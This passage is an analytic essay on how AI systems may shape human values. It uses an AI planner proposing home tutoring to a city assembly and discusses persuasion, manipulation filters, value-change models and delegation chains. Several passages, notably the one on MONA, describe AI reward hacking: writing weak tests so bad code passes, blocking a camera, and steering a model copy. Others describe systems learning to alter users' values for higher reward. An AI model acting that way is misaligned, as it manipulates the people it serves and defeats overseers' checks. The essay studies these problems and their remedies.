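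Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, also found that reasons made no difference, and suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. By contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that AI recommendations had more influence when they came with reasoning. If reasons do little, asking the planner to explain its moral advice will not ensure that the assembly's members think it through.

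People may also seek such advice because they like it. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment whose participants preferred ChatGPT's ethical advice to that of the philosopher and New York Times columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah 59.6% of the time. None of this shows that people's deeper values changed. Someone who decides that the uncle should lose the laptop may care about promises as much as ever. But a planner that needs only one vote could get it by changing how members apply their values to the case being voted on.

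### Manipulation and legitimate argument

The assembly should not reject every message that might change its values, because some changes are improvements, and a test for manipulation has to allow them. For example, members who had never thought much about bullied children might hear the planner describe those children's days and rightly come to care more about them.

Landes and colleagues distinguish between deferring to an adviser and weighing the adviser's reasons. By this test, members may change their minds if they have judged for themselves that the reasons are good. But a planner could give thirty true and relevant reasons for home tutoring and leave out ten equally good ones against it, and a member who weighed all thirty carefully could still be misled by the selection. The test can also be too strict, since it may be sensible to defer to a colleague who has spent twenty years working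 with disabled children.

Another test is whether the influence would persist once people were told about it. If members would discount the stories about bullying after learning that the planner chose them because they made people care less about classmates, the stories were manipulative. But some influence persists after disclosure even though it isn't an argument. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the writing assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, and that neither disclosure reduced the shift in their attitudes. Asking people whether they are happy with the influence would not solve this, because Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that could have distorted their judgement.

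A third approach compares the result with what fair discussion would have produced. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls, in which ordinary people discuss a policy with one another and researchers record how their views change. In a randomised experiment with six AI models, other people discussed the same policies with a chatbot, and researchers checked whether their views shifted in a similar way. A big advantage of this approach is that it can be measured. But the test would fail a planner with a sound argument that nobody in the poll had thought of, and it would pass one that used lies to bring people to the same views as the poll. The participants in a deliberative poll on home tutoring would also all have grown up with classmates.

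Of these tests, the reasons test seems the most useful for an assembly that votes on proposals, if the assembly also requires members to hear the reasons on both sides. Someone other than the planner would still need to supply the reasons the planner left out.

### Defences

The simplest defence is for members to write down how much they care about each effect before they see a proposal. If a member's recorded weight on companionship was 33% and is 30% after the planner's presentation, the member can ask what caused the change. If the cause was a good argument, it should still seem good when the member explains it to someone who has not heard the presentation. The record doesn't show whether the change was an improvement, and a member who treated it as binding would be unable to learn from a good argument. It also doesn't protect against earlier influence. If the planner had been shaping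 the city's culture for a decade, members would be recording values it had given them.

A delay could also help, because the effects of persuasion fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 15% of the AI systems' effect remained after five to ten months. The assembly might require six months between the planner's last message and the vote. But the planner would have to avoid all contact with members during those months, including through the writing assistants and advisers they used every day.

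The city could also measure the planner's influence directly by choosing 2,000 residents at random, letting half talk to the planner, and giving the other half only an auditor's list of the plan's effects. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference in support of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. If both groups expected the same effects but the first cared less about companionship, the planner would have changed values as well as beliefs. This test would not detect slow changes in culture, which would affect both groups equally.

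Warnings have had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning gave participants some protection when they read it before an AI system tried to change their views. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warnings about the writing assistant did not protect participants. Warnings may help people resist an argument they expect, but help less when the influence comes through suggestions for their own writing.

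Rival advisers could supply the reasons the planner leaves out. But if persuasion depends on the number of claims, members might side with whichever adviser made more. The assembly could limit each side to, say, a dozen claims and have auditors check them, since the AI systems lost their advantage over coached debaters when they had to write like people. It would also need to know who built the advisers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that even if both sides have equally persuasive AI, the companies that supply it gain power because they can decide which positions their systems argue for. Two advisers built on the same model might also share a blind spot about childhood.

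An AI filter would go further by reading messages before the members do and flagging or blocking manipulative ones. Paul Christiano thinks that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. The argument is clearest when the attacker generates many messages and sends the one it predicts will work best. A defender with equal ability can make the same prediction and warn the recipient of the message's likely effect. If Christiano is right, the assembly's filter needs to be only about as capable as the planner.

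Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that predicting a message's effect is not enough. Dai was concerned about an attack in which an AI system optimises a seemingly ordinary conversation about what is right to lead to a particular conclusion. The conversation might rest on a philosophical mistake that neither the listener nor the listener's AI can detect. Christiano agreed that the comparison is less clear when nobody can tell manipulation from honest deliberation, but thought a defender would notice if a speaker's errors kept leading in the same direction.

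The filter needs a rough estimate of how good the case for a proposal is to tell a biased speaker from a good case. Suppose half of the honest points anyone could make about home tutoring favour it. Ten favourable points in a row would then occur by chance about once in a thousand times, so the filter should treat that as a sign that the planner is selecting them. But if 90% of honest points favour tutoring, ten in a row would occur 35% of the time. Christiano expected this difficulty to arise mainly when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the listener and the listener's AI do not. The assembly is often in that position, because the planner knows more about the proposal than anyone else in the city.

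A filter could also itself influence values. Dai worried that it would have to predict how a person would naturally change their mind, and treat anything unexpected as a sign of manipulation. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted and let through. If a member thought hard about home tutoring and honestly came to support it, the other members' filters might block the speech explaining why.

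## Whose values count when a proposal changes what people want?

Even if filters kept every manipulative message from the assembly, the plan itself could change the city's values once it took effect. On the earlier scale from 0 (all classrooms) to 10 (all tutors), the assembly's ideal is 4, so it prefers the status quo at 0 to the full plan at 10. But suppose that children raised by tutors grow up with an ideal of 9. The full plan would be one step from their ideal and a return to classrooms nine steps away, so they may all be glad that the assembly approved the plan.

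If the assembly votes no, children will go on growing up with classmates, will presumably keep today's ideal of 4, and will be glad of the decision. Whichever way the members vote, the people who grow up with the result will approve of it, so the members can't settle the matter by asking which decision later generations will endorse.

### Wanting what is available

In the fable, a hungry fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to introduce *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. If satisfying people's wants were the only test of a policy, keeping the grapes from the fox would do no harm, because the fox doesn't want them. But the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because it cannot have them, so its lack of interest is a poor reason to withhold them.

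Adults raised by tutors might likewise say that they never wanted classmates. Asking whether they had merely resigned themselves might not help, because they might not know. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, people unconsciously give up a desire because it is painful to want something out of reach.

Elster also points out that if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so the aim of satisfying preferences would give no guidance. Even partial adaptation makes approval weak evidence. Suppose the chance that most tutored adults would approve of the plan is 95% if it had been good for them and 80% if it had been bad. For a member who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the plan was good, majority approval would raise that probability to only 54%, while majority disapproval would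 lower it to 20%.

However, adapting to circumstances is often sensible. Someone who will never play professional football and comes to love refereeing has not made a mistake. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and distinguishes them from irrational ones by the person's own appraisal of the preference. A tutored adult who learned why they had never wanted classmates, and was content with the explanation, might pass this test. But the same upbringing would also have shaped the adult's standards for appraising that preference.

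### The would-be poet

Adaptation tends to make people more content with what they have, but people can also change so that getting what they wanted makes them miserable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts such a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

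If an assistant helps Derek achieve his ambition, he will no longer want the life it brings by the time he has it, but if the assistant goes by his later feelings, it will ignore what he most wants now.

The kind of desire Derek has may matter. A conference talk, Oxford Podcasts' *Past Desires and Well-being* (2013), distinguishes desires that people want satisfied only if they still have them from desires without that condition. People who want ice cream tomorrow usually want it only if they will still feel like it then. Derek's ambition seems to have no such condition. The talk argues that satisfying a past desire about the present does not add to a person's well-being, even if well-being consists in getting what one wants.

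Members of the assembly could want classmates for the city's children in either way. One member might want this only as long as the children do, and would accept a plan that stopped them wanting classmates. Another might think that children should have friends at school whether or not they would miss them. Predicting that nobody will miss classmates resolves only the first member's concern.

### A model in which values can change

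AI researchers often describe a system's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, and that action and the current state of the world determine how likely each next state is. A reward function scores what happened. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score. The reward function represents what people want, and it never changes.

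Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible sets of values a person could have;
- *A*, the actions open to the system;
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that the next state is *s*′ and the person's next values are θ′, given the present state *s*, the present values θ and the action *a*;
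- *R*(θ, *s*, *a*, *s*′), how good that step is according to the values θ.

θ also covers beliefs and moods, but this section is about values. The system's actions affect θ through *T*. Because *R* takes θ as an input, it can score any step using any set of values, including values the person doesn't hold at that step.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original values at the next step.

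| Score for one step | Show the content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original values | −100 | 10 |
| By his values once converted | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. Over *n* steps, doing nothing earns 10*n*. Showing the content every time costs 100 at the first step, while Bob still has his original values, and earns 100 at every step after that:

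−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100*n* − 200.

This is more than 10*n* whenever *n* is at least 3. Over ten steps, converting Bob yields 800 and leaving him alone yields 100. Adding up satisfaction as people feel it is enough to make the system favor converting people, even if nobody gives it that aim.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of values and one irreversible change between them. If average satisfaction per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough period the best policy is to bring the change about, however low satisfaction is at first. The same reasoning could easily favour home tutoring, because a childhood with tutors lasts thirteen years and the adult life after it might last sixty.

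### Five choices of whose values to use

Let *r*(θ, *t*) be the score of step *t* under the values θ. Bob's values are θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θₙ at the end. The table shows five totals that a system could maximise and what each gives for Bob over ten steps.

| Whose values count | Total, added over all steps | Do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | *r*(θ₀, *t*) | 100 | −1,000 |
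| Momentary | *r*(θₜ, *t*) | 100 | 800 |
| Final | *r*(θₙ, *t*) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Without influence | the average of *r*(θ, *t*), weighting each θ by its probability at step *t* if the system does nothing | 100 | −1,000 |
| Privileged | *r*(θ\*, *t*), where θ\* is the "correct" set | 100 if θ\* is Bob's original set, −1,000 if it is the converted set | −1,000 or 1,000 |

Bob's initial values protect him only because he starts out unconverted. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, the same formula would favour keeping him one. If he later lost interest, it would favour converting him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even if the user would have questioned them later.

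Using initial values does not even stop the system from changing them. Derek's initial values favour becoming a poet, and becoming one changes those values. He would then score each further step at −10, but the assistant would keep encouraging him to pursue an ambition he no longer had.

Initial values may also stop making sense in the world that the system creates. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed description of values will fit such a world badly because the concepts it uses change meaning. If the assembly wrote down that every child should have classmates, a later planner might count children who log in to the same lesson but never meet, though today's members have had no reason to decide whether such children are classmates.

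Judging a proposal by the values people hold at each moment fails, as it did with Bob. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to judging outcomes this way.

The case for using final values is that people often judge an experience better once it is over. But a system can change the people who do the judging. Under final values, converting Bob scores higher than doing nothing even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob scores the conversion at 100, while the original Bob would have scored doing nothing at 10. The school plan would also do very well by this standard, since its only judges would be adults who grew up with the tutors.

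Using the values people would have had without the influence allows for values that change on their own. If Bob was going to lose his taste for some kind of programme anyway, the system could take that into account. But it could not count any improvement in his values that depended on its help. It would also still push Derek into poetry, because his ambition would have lasted if nobody had influenced it. For a city, this choice requires forecasting what residents would have come to want with no planner, but with advertisers, employers and neighbouring cities still influencing them.

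A rule could judge the outcome by a privileged set of values, such as those people would hold if they knew more and reasoned better. That is fine if someone has identified the right values. But the members wanted a rule because they disagreed about which values were right, and this rule requires them to have settled that already.

Carroll and colleagues also consider two ways to limit the system rather than change the judge. The first forbids the system to alter how people's values would have developed without it. In most of their examples, the system could then do nothing, and almost any change to schooling would break the rule. The second restricts the system to planning one step at a time, so that it cannot plan to benefit from later changes in what people want. The system may still change people by accident. For example, a news service that optimizes only for the next click will choose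 clickbait, even though this disillusions its readers.

### A veto for every possible self

The eighth objective starts from a requirement that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy may go ahead only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of values that the person could come to have. If *EU*(θ, π) is the expected total score of policy π according to θ, the condition is

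*EU*(θ, π) ≥ *EU*(θ, inaction) for every reachable θ.

A set of values is reachable if some policy would give the person a chance of holding it. The system must choose a qualifying policy that cannot be made better as judged by one set of values without becoming worse as judged by another.

This amounts to giving each possible self a veto, with inaction as the default. It works well when the selves agree on what is worst. In one example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think either career is better than staying undecided, so an AI adviser may encourage either one.

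In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction, because his original self ranks doing nothing above every alternative and so vetoes everything else. The same will happen whenever inaction is the single best policy for even one possible self. The converted Bob would score ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but he can't prevent it, because a veto can only block departures from inaction.

The school proposal has more room for agreement. People with an ideal of 4 accept anything up to 8, and people with an ideal of 9 prefer all of those options to 0. The full plan at 10 fails, but a compromise between 4 and 8 passes. Suppose, though, that a badly run version of the plan could produce adults who hated tutoring and had an ideal of 0. Nobody intends to run it badly, but those adults are reachable, so they get a veto too. They reject everything above 0, so no compromise passes.

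The rule therefore becomes more cautious as the proposer becomes more capable. If a planner could give people almost any values, almost any self would be reachable, including fanatics who would veto building a library. Counting only the selves that a particular policy might produce would avoid this, but someone would then have to justify ignoring the others.

The result also depends on the starting point. If the city starts with classrooms, people with an ideal of 4 veto the full plan. If it already had tutors for everything, people with an ideal of 9 would veto a complete return to classrooms. So two cities with the same options and the same possible selves would each have to keep what they had.

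### Is there a better formula?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Designers have to choose between acting only where a person's selves before and after the change all agree that it adds value, which favours inaction, and deciding for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

The paper's examples are tiny and invented. Each shows that a formula can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people, and a ninth formula might do better. The paper also makes a separate, more general argument. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The scores and transitions are the same as in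 Bob's case.

Any formula that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. Someone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone but the trainer should nudge Diana must reject every such formula, including ones nobody has invented yet. A good rule probably needs information that the numbers leave out, because few people would treat every case like Bob's and every case like Diana's the same way. A reader could still deny that these two cases differ, perhaps because the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left in peace.

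In the most direct response so far, *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) agree that the unanimity rule would often recommend inaction, and argue that AI systems cannot avoid influencing what people want. They propose five constraints on this influence. A system should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, and people should not later regret the result. Their preferences should not drift more than a set amount from a baseline, and their factual errors should not grow. When the system is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

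Home tutoring would pass the test of regret, because Kanwal and Tran apply it using people's final values. An honest planner would not add to anyone's factual errors either. The cap might stop the plan if it were set low enough. If tutored adults gave companionship a weight of 15% instead of the 33% they would otherwise have given it, a cap of 20 percentage points would allow the change and a cap of 10 would forbid it. Kanwal and Tran leave both the cap and the baseline open, and say that setting them involves value judgements. Their constraints show the assembly where it has to make those judgements, but have not yet been tested with real people.

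### Adding up the selves

Someone could combine the different sets of values instead of choosing one or giving each a veto. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes deciding whether to adopt a child when his present values might favour staying child-free and his values as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, give each self a weight, and choose the option with the highest weighted average.

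A simple version for the city uses today's values and those that residents would have later. Suppose that by today's values, tutoring scores −40 and classrooms score 10, while people raised by tutors would rate tutoring at 30. If today's values have weight *w*, tutoring's combined score is −40*w* + 30(1 − *w*), or 30 − 70*w*. Classrooms would leave the city's values unchanged, so their score stays at 10 for any *w*. Tutoring scores higher if *w* is below 2/7, or about 29%.

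This improves on a veto, because a small loss to one self no longer blocks a large gain to another. But the planner can raise the average by making later residents easier to please. If it raised children who would rate life with tutors at 90, it would choose tutoring for any *w* below about 62%, even though today's residents disliked tutoring as much as before.

Carroll and colleagues give a starker example, which is an objection to maximizing momentary satisfaction and not to Pettigrew's view. Under a person's original values, being left alone scores 5 and being influenced scores 0. Influence would give them new values, under which being left alone scores 25 and being influenced scores 20. Being left alone scores higher under both sets of values. But over ten steps, leaving the person alone totals 50, while influencing them until the last step and then stopping totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.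 The system gets the higher total by giving the person values under which everything scores higher, even though they would prefer not to be influenced under either set.

Pettigrew could answer that such selves deserve little weight, or that their higher scores are on a different scale. Either reply might be right, but the weights would then need their own justification. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's proposal is a significant step forward, but they raise two further problems. First, a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may keep abandoning plans halfway through. Second, it is unclear how to separate the weights from the values, since Bob's horror of becoming a happy conspiracy theorist may already express how little he thinks that future self should count.

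### Does it matter how the values changed?

The numbers don't reflect how Bob and Diana came to change. Bob's new values rest on conspiracy theories, whereas Diana changed after getting up and exercising. Perhaps we can tell which values to trust by looking at how they came about.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn what they wanted all along from people whose values actually change. If tutored adults had found out that school friendships never mattered much to anyone's happiness, today's members should want to know that, and could treat the adults' judgement as a better-informed version of their own. But if growing up with tutors had changed what the adults needed, their contentment would be little evidence that today's members had got anything wrong.

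A record of what people said before and after is not enough to tell these apart. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes from a study of people whose moral judgements shifted over time that designers need to understand the mechanism behind such shifts. A gradual shift might mean that someone was working out a considered view, which an AI system should follow, or it might be a change that the system should ignore.

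A rule against counting values that a policy has produced would exclude too much. The members care about classmates partly because an earlier generation built classrooms and sent them there, and they didn't choose that upbringing either. If the tutored adults' values are suspect because a school system formed them, the members' values are suspect for the same reason.

A narrower rule could depend on how the school system formed the adults' preferences. The tutors might have hidden what classrooms were like, or the planner might have chosen lessons because they made later voters easier to win over. Either would be a good reason to distrust the adults' approval. The city could also test for sour grapes by giving tutored sixteen-year-olds a real place in a classroom for a year. If most still preferred their tutors, the absence of classrooms could not fully explain the preference. But some might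 dislike the classroom only because they had never learned to get on in a group.

But a bad history does not make a value wrong or stop it from counting once people hold it. Members may be right to care about bullied children even if the planner used misleading stories to make them care. In *Nudging for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges him into adopting a child. He would approve afterwards, because by then he would value bringing up that child, but he thinks the government would have overstepped its remit by changing his ends. Carroll and colleagues report that he proposes a test: people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. The nudge towards adoption fails this test if he opposed it beforehand, but his love for the child should still count.

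How a change came about can therefore help to show whether the proposer was entitled to bring it about, but it does not settle whose values count afterwards. If the city had adopted tutoring because of a lie, a later assembly deciding whether to reopen the classrooms would still have to consider what the adults who had been tutored wanted.

Today's assembly is in a different position, because those adults' values will exist only if it votes yes. It has no good reason to favour the plan because of approval that the plan itself would create. Members have to vote with their current values, but these can include views about how values should change. A member might welcome a generation that needed less company, provided its children had known company and could have had more. Another might think that people needing each other is part of a good life, and vote no even if every child would grow up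 content.

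## Can the judgement be left to people who will understand more later?

The members have to vote now, but they could judge only the next step and leave the question of what a city without classmates would be worth in thirty years to people who will know more. Christiano and colleagues sketched a scheme of this kind in 2021, in an appendix to their report on getting AI systems to reveal facts that people cannot see. They argue that even an honest system could not simply tell people how good a distant future would be, because understanding the answer might require concepts that people do not yet have.

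### A chain of delegates

In the scheme, a person judges only what happens to them over roughly the next 24 hours, and uses this judgement to choose whom to trust next. They would usually choose themselves a day later, but they could choose somebody else if they were about to die or knew a wiser person.

Suppose an AI system is deciding whether to lock its owner's door. The owner asks what tomorrow would be like in each case and learns they would get fed if the system locked the door and miss a meal if it didn't. The owner therefore prefers to delegate the judgement to tomorrow's self behind the locked door. That self chooses a delegate in the same way, and the process continues until the delegates understand enough to judge distant outcomes. The system then takes whichever action the last delegate likes best.

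Because the system has to act today, it predicts what each delegate would say instead of waiting to ask. Christiano and colleagues do not expect it to predict the opinions of distant people in any detail. They think it could do well enough by keeping people safe, acquiring resources useful for many purposes, and letting later people decide how to use them. This plan assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is easy, and that people will accept AI systems that mostly wait for instructions.

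A predicted chain would give the assembly an answer now, but the answer would come from the planner. The city could instead live through the chain, one year at a time.

### The school proposal, year by year

The assembly cannot design the steps, but it can reject any plan that moves too far at once until the planner offers a smaller one. The chain might then go like this:

| Year | What the members know | What they decide |
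|---|---|---|
| 0 | Classrooms only | Whether they would trust next year's assembly if tutors taught mathematics at home two mornings a week |
| 1 | A year of those mornings | Whether they would trust the assembly of year 2 if tutors took over two full days |
| 5 | Children who have spent much of primary school at home | Whether another day at home would leave next year's assembly as well informed and as free to choose |
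| 13 | School-leavers who had tutors for part of every week | Whether to let some districts go further |
| 30 | Members who themselves grew up with different mixtures | Whether the city should raise children without classmates |

In year 0, the members judge only whether next year's assembly would still hear from teachers as well as the planner, and whether anything would have happened to its members that today's members would object to. They don't judge the outcome in year 30. The assembly of year 30 would not have seen a city in which no child had classmates either, but it would be judging a much smaller change from what it knew.

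If the planner proposed the full plan at once, it might pass this test. Next year's assembly would contain the same adults with nearly the same values, so today's members would trust its judgement. But by then teachers might have found other work and the city might have sold its schools. The members therefore have to ask what next year's assembly will still be able to do, as well as whether it will judge well.

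Christiano and colleagues noticed a related difficulty. A delegate may find that things have gone badly and wish the AI system had acted differently earlier. They want the system to take such regrets into account before it acts, but say that this complicates the scheme considerably. For the city, it would mean that the planner should leave the school buildings alone in year 0 if the assembly of year 8 would regret losing them.

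### The paperclip advertisement

Christiano and colleagues give an example of what could go wrong if we skipped the chain and asked the people of year 30 whether they are glad. A brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist makes a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them.

In hindsight, the viewer would say the advertisement did a great deal of good, since they are delighted and can find nothing wrong with the reasoning that led there. An AI system trained on such verdicts would have no reason to warn anyone about the advertisement and some reason to show it. With foresight, the viewer would see a life spent making paperclips as a waste and choose to avoid it.

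A chain of short steps could still miss the danger, because nothing looks wrong on the day after the advertisement. The proposed remedy is to compare many possible futures. Before watching, the viewer has no strong preference among many advertisements. Nearly all the viewer's possible later selves would think a world of paperclips was bad, and only the one who saw this advertisement would love it. The viewer can therefore reject that self's opinion without knowing how the advertisement works.

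Suppose the planner could open its presentation to the assembly with any of 100 true stories, and the members don't mind which. If the plan would pass after only three of them, and the planner tells one of those three, the members have good reason to distrust their approval. But to discover this, somebody would have to predict how the members would vote after each story, and 99 of those votes will never happen. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether an AI system could answer such questions.

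The usual result can also be wrong. They imagine that people can reason well only in the air they are used to, and that in most other atmospheres they go mad too gradually for an observer to notice. Most possible futures would then lead to the same mad conclusion, and the rare sane one would look like the work of a manipulator. So they would trust the usual result unless some other situation was closer to the conditions people are adapted to. This exception seems to favour letting children grow up together, as they nearly always have. It would also have counted against compulsory schools when those were new.

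### When the future is baffling

Foresight works well on the advertisement because an obsession with paperclips is obviously odd. A real future might contain unfamiliar technologies, customs and beliefs all at once. People judging it from outside might not know whether its inhabitants were happy because things had gone well or because something had changed them. They would be tempted to choose the future whose people seemed most content. That would bring back the problem with hindsight, even though the vote comes first.

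The same thing could happen if the planner replaced a description of a child's day with a future resident's essay about how good the schools are. The more the assembly relies on future residents' opinions, the more it defers to people the plan has shaped. Facts, such as who a child talks to during the day, are safer evidence.

Paul Christiano replies that each judgement in the chain should be about as hard as deciding what to do tomorrow or planning one's next year. In his example, people today might not be able to tell whether life in 2030 was going well. They would leave that to someone in 2029, after someone in 2028 had confirmed that 2029 was going well. People's wisdom would not have to grow as fast as AI systems' abilities, because the systems would protect them while they took their time. He finds the process a bit scary and isn't very confident that people will manage it well, but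 he thinks it is no worse than how everyone already chooses what kind of person to become.

This is a good answer as long as each year resembles the one before. If AI compressed thirty years of change into one, next year would be as baffling as 2056 is now. The assembly could slow changes to its own schools, but not everything else that might change how its members think.

### What thirty handovers preserve

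Christiano and colleagues compare the chain to a bucket brigade, a line of people who pass water from hand to hand towards a fire. They acknowledge that small errors at each step could send the process off course. If each yearly handover preserves 98% of what matters, the share left after thirty years is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55,

or about 55%. To keep 90%, each handover would have to preserve about 99.65%. With daily handovers, as in the original scheme, there would be almost 11,000 of them in thirty years. To keep even 55%, each could lose only about one part in 18,000.

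The calculation assumes that every handover loses the same share of what is left and that nobody recovers what was lost. Real errors could be much smaller or larger. Suppose the assembly's ideal starts at 4 on the scale from all classrooms to all tutors and moves 0.2 steps each year for 30 years. If the direction is chosen randomly and independently each year, the ideal will typically end up about 0.2 × √30, or 1.1 steps, from where it began. If a planner nudges it towards tutoring every year, it will move six steps and reach 10. The yearly change is the same size in both cases, so an assembly that looked only at the past year could not tell which was happening.

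Losses can also lead to further losses, because an assembly that cares slightly less about friendship may trust successors who care less still. If the yearly loss were 2% in the first decade, 4% in the second and 6% in the third, only 29% would be left.

But a chain can also correct itself. If each assembly restored a tenth of everything lost so far, the share would settle at about 85% instead of continuing to fall. Members can restore something only if they notice that it is missing. The city could keep a record of why earlier members valued classmates, or compare its conclusions every few years with those of a city that had kept its classrooms and used a different planner. The two cities would be unlikely to make the same mistakes, so growing disagreement between them would be a reason to look for the cause.

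Not every change is a loss. A later assembly might have stopped caring about something because it understood the matter better, and today's members would have counted that among the missing 2%.

### Training an AI system on approval in foresight

Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed a way to train AI systems by judging in foresight. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) wanted to prevent some forms of reward hacking, which is when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on schemes that need several steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. A human overseer may not recognise such a scheme even after seeing all of it.

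In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action that maximises

reward for this step + rewards expected from later steps.

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes the second term:

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer approves an action based on how useful they predict it will be, without seeing its results. The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from an early step that sets up a later trick.

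Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three small settings. In one, a language model had to write tests for a computer program and then write the program. It received one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA received the same rewards for each step. Its total measured reward was lower, but it wrote better programs. In another setting, ordinary training taught a model to pass on information it was supposed to leave out, and MONA did not.

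The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the round when it saw a box go in, so an agent could get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original team's data that agents with ordinary training cheated this way 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA never did, and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

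MONA can keep a system from learning good actions that overseers don't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it beforehand, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. An assembly that used MONA to train a planner would likewise miss any excellent school plan whose merits nobody could see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

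The protection disappears if approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the model learned to steer the copy, and the hacking came back. *MONA three month later*, an update by the same team, adds that the protection also fails if the overseer rates the outcome predicted by a highly accurate forecast, such as one from a prediction market. Traders who spotted a trick would expect it to earn a high reward, so the overseer would approve it without learning what it was. This is a reason not to train a planner on the prices in Hanson's betting markets, however accurate they are.

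MONA also leaves a system with an incentive to manipulate the overseer's opinion of the present step. A planner trained this way could still gain from telling stories about bullied children before today's vote. But it would gain nothing from making the assembly that sits in year 10 easier to please, so the method would remove the incentive for the slowest kind of value shaping.

It is unclear how well this works with imperfect overseers. Heath replaced the perfect overseer on the grid with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time. Training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for deception by AI agents, but MONA has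 been tested mainly on toy problems, so there is little evidence yet that it works beyond them.

*RLHS* (2025) found that ratings given after evaluators saw simulated consequences of an AI system's advice produced more useful advisers than immediate ratings did. The result held across three kinds of advice and in experiments with people. Farquhar and colleagues respond that this kind of hindsight can reduce flattery, which takes only one step, but encourages schemes that take several. They would rather deal with flattery in other ways.

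Both results make sense if hindsight is reliable only when the outcome doesn't change the judge's values. Someone who buys a bad refrigerator on an AI system's advice still wants one that keeps milk cold, so they can report that the advice was bad. Someone who watched the paperclip advertisement can't be trusted in the same way, because it may have changed what they want. The assembly could therefore judge tutoring costs after seeing the results, but it should judge changes in what children want before they happen.

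### Keeping competition out of deliberation

A chain of assemblies could go wrong even if nobody manipulated it. If neighbouring cities were attracting employers with cheap home tutoring, each assembly might choose successors who would win the employers back, whether or not those successors thought well about childhood. The competition for employers would bias every handover in the same direction.

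Christiano has a similar concern about humanity as a whole. Competition rewards communities for becoming whatever wins, handing decisions to whichever AI is available first, and adopting the ideas that spread best, whereas deliberation is supposed to let people become who they want to be and believe what they have good reason to believe. Wei Dai has long argued that persuasion makes competition and deliberation hard to separate, because the same conversation can help people think and win them over to somebody's side.

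The competitors could agree to stop until they had worked out what they wanted. Christiano thinks this is asking a lot, since they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage. His alternative is to *decouple* deliberation from competition. AI systems would earn money for people and protect them, while the people took as long as they needed to decide how to use the proceeds. The assembly could then spend thirty years thinking about schools while its AI systems kept the city prosperous.

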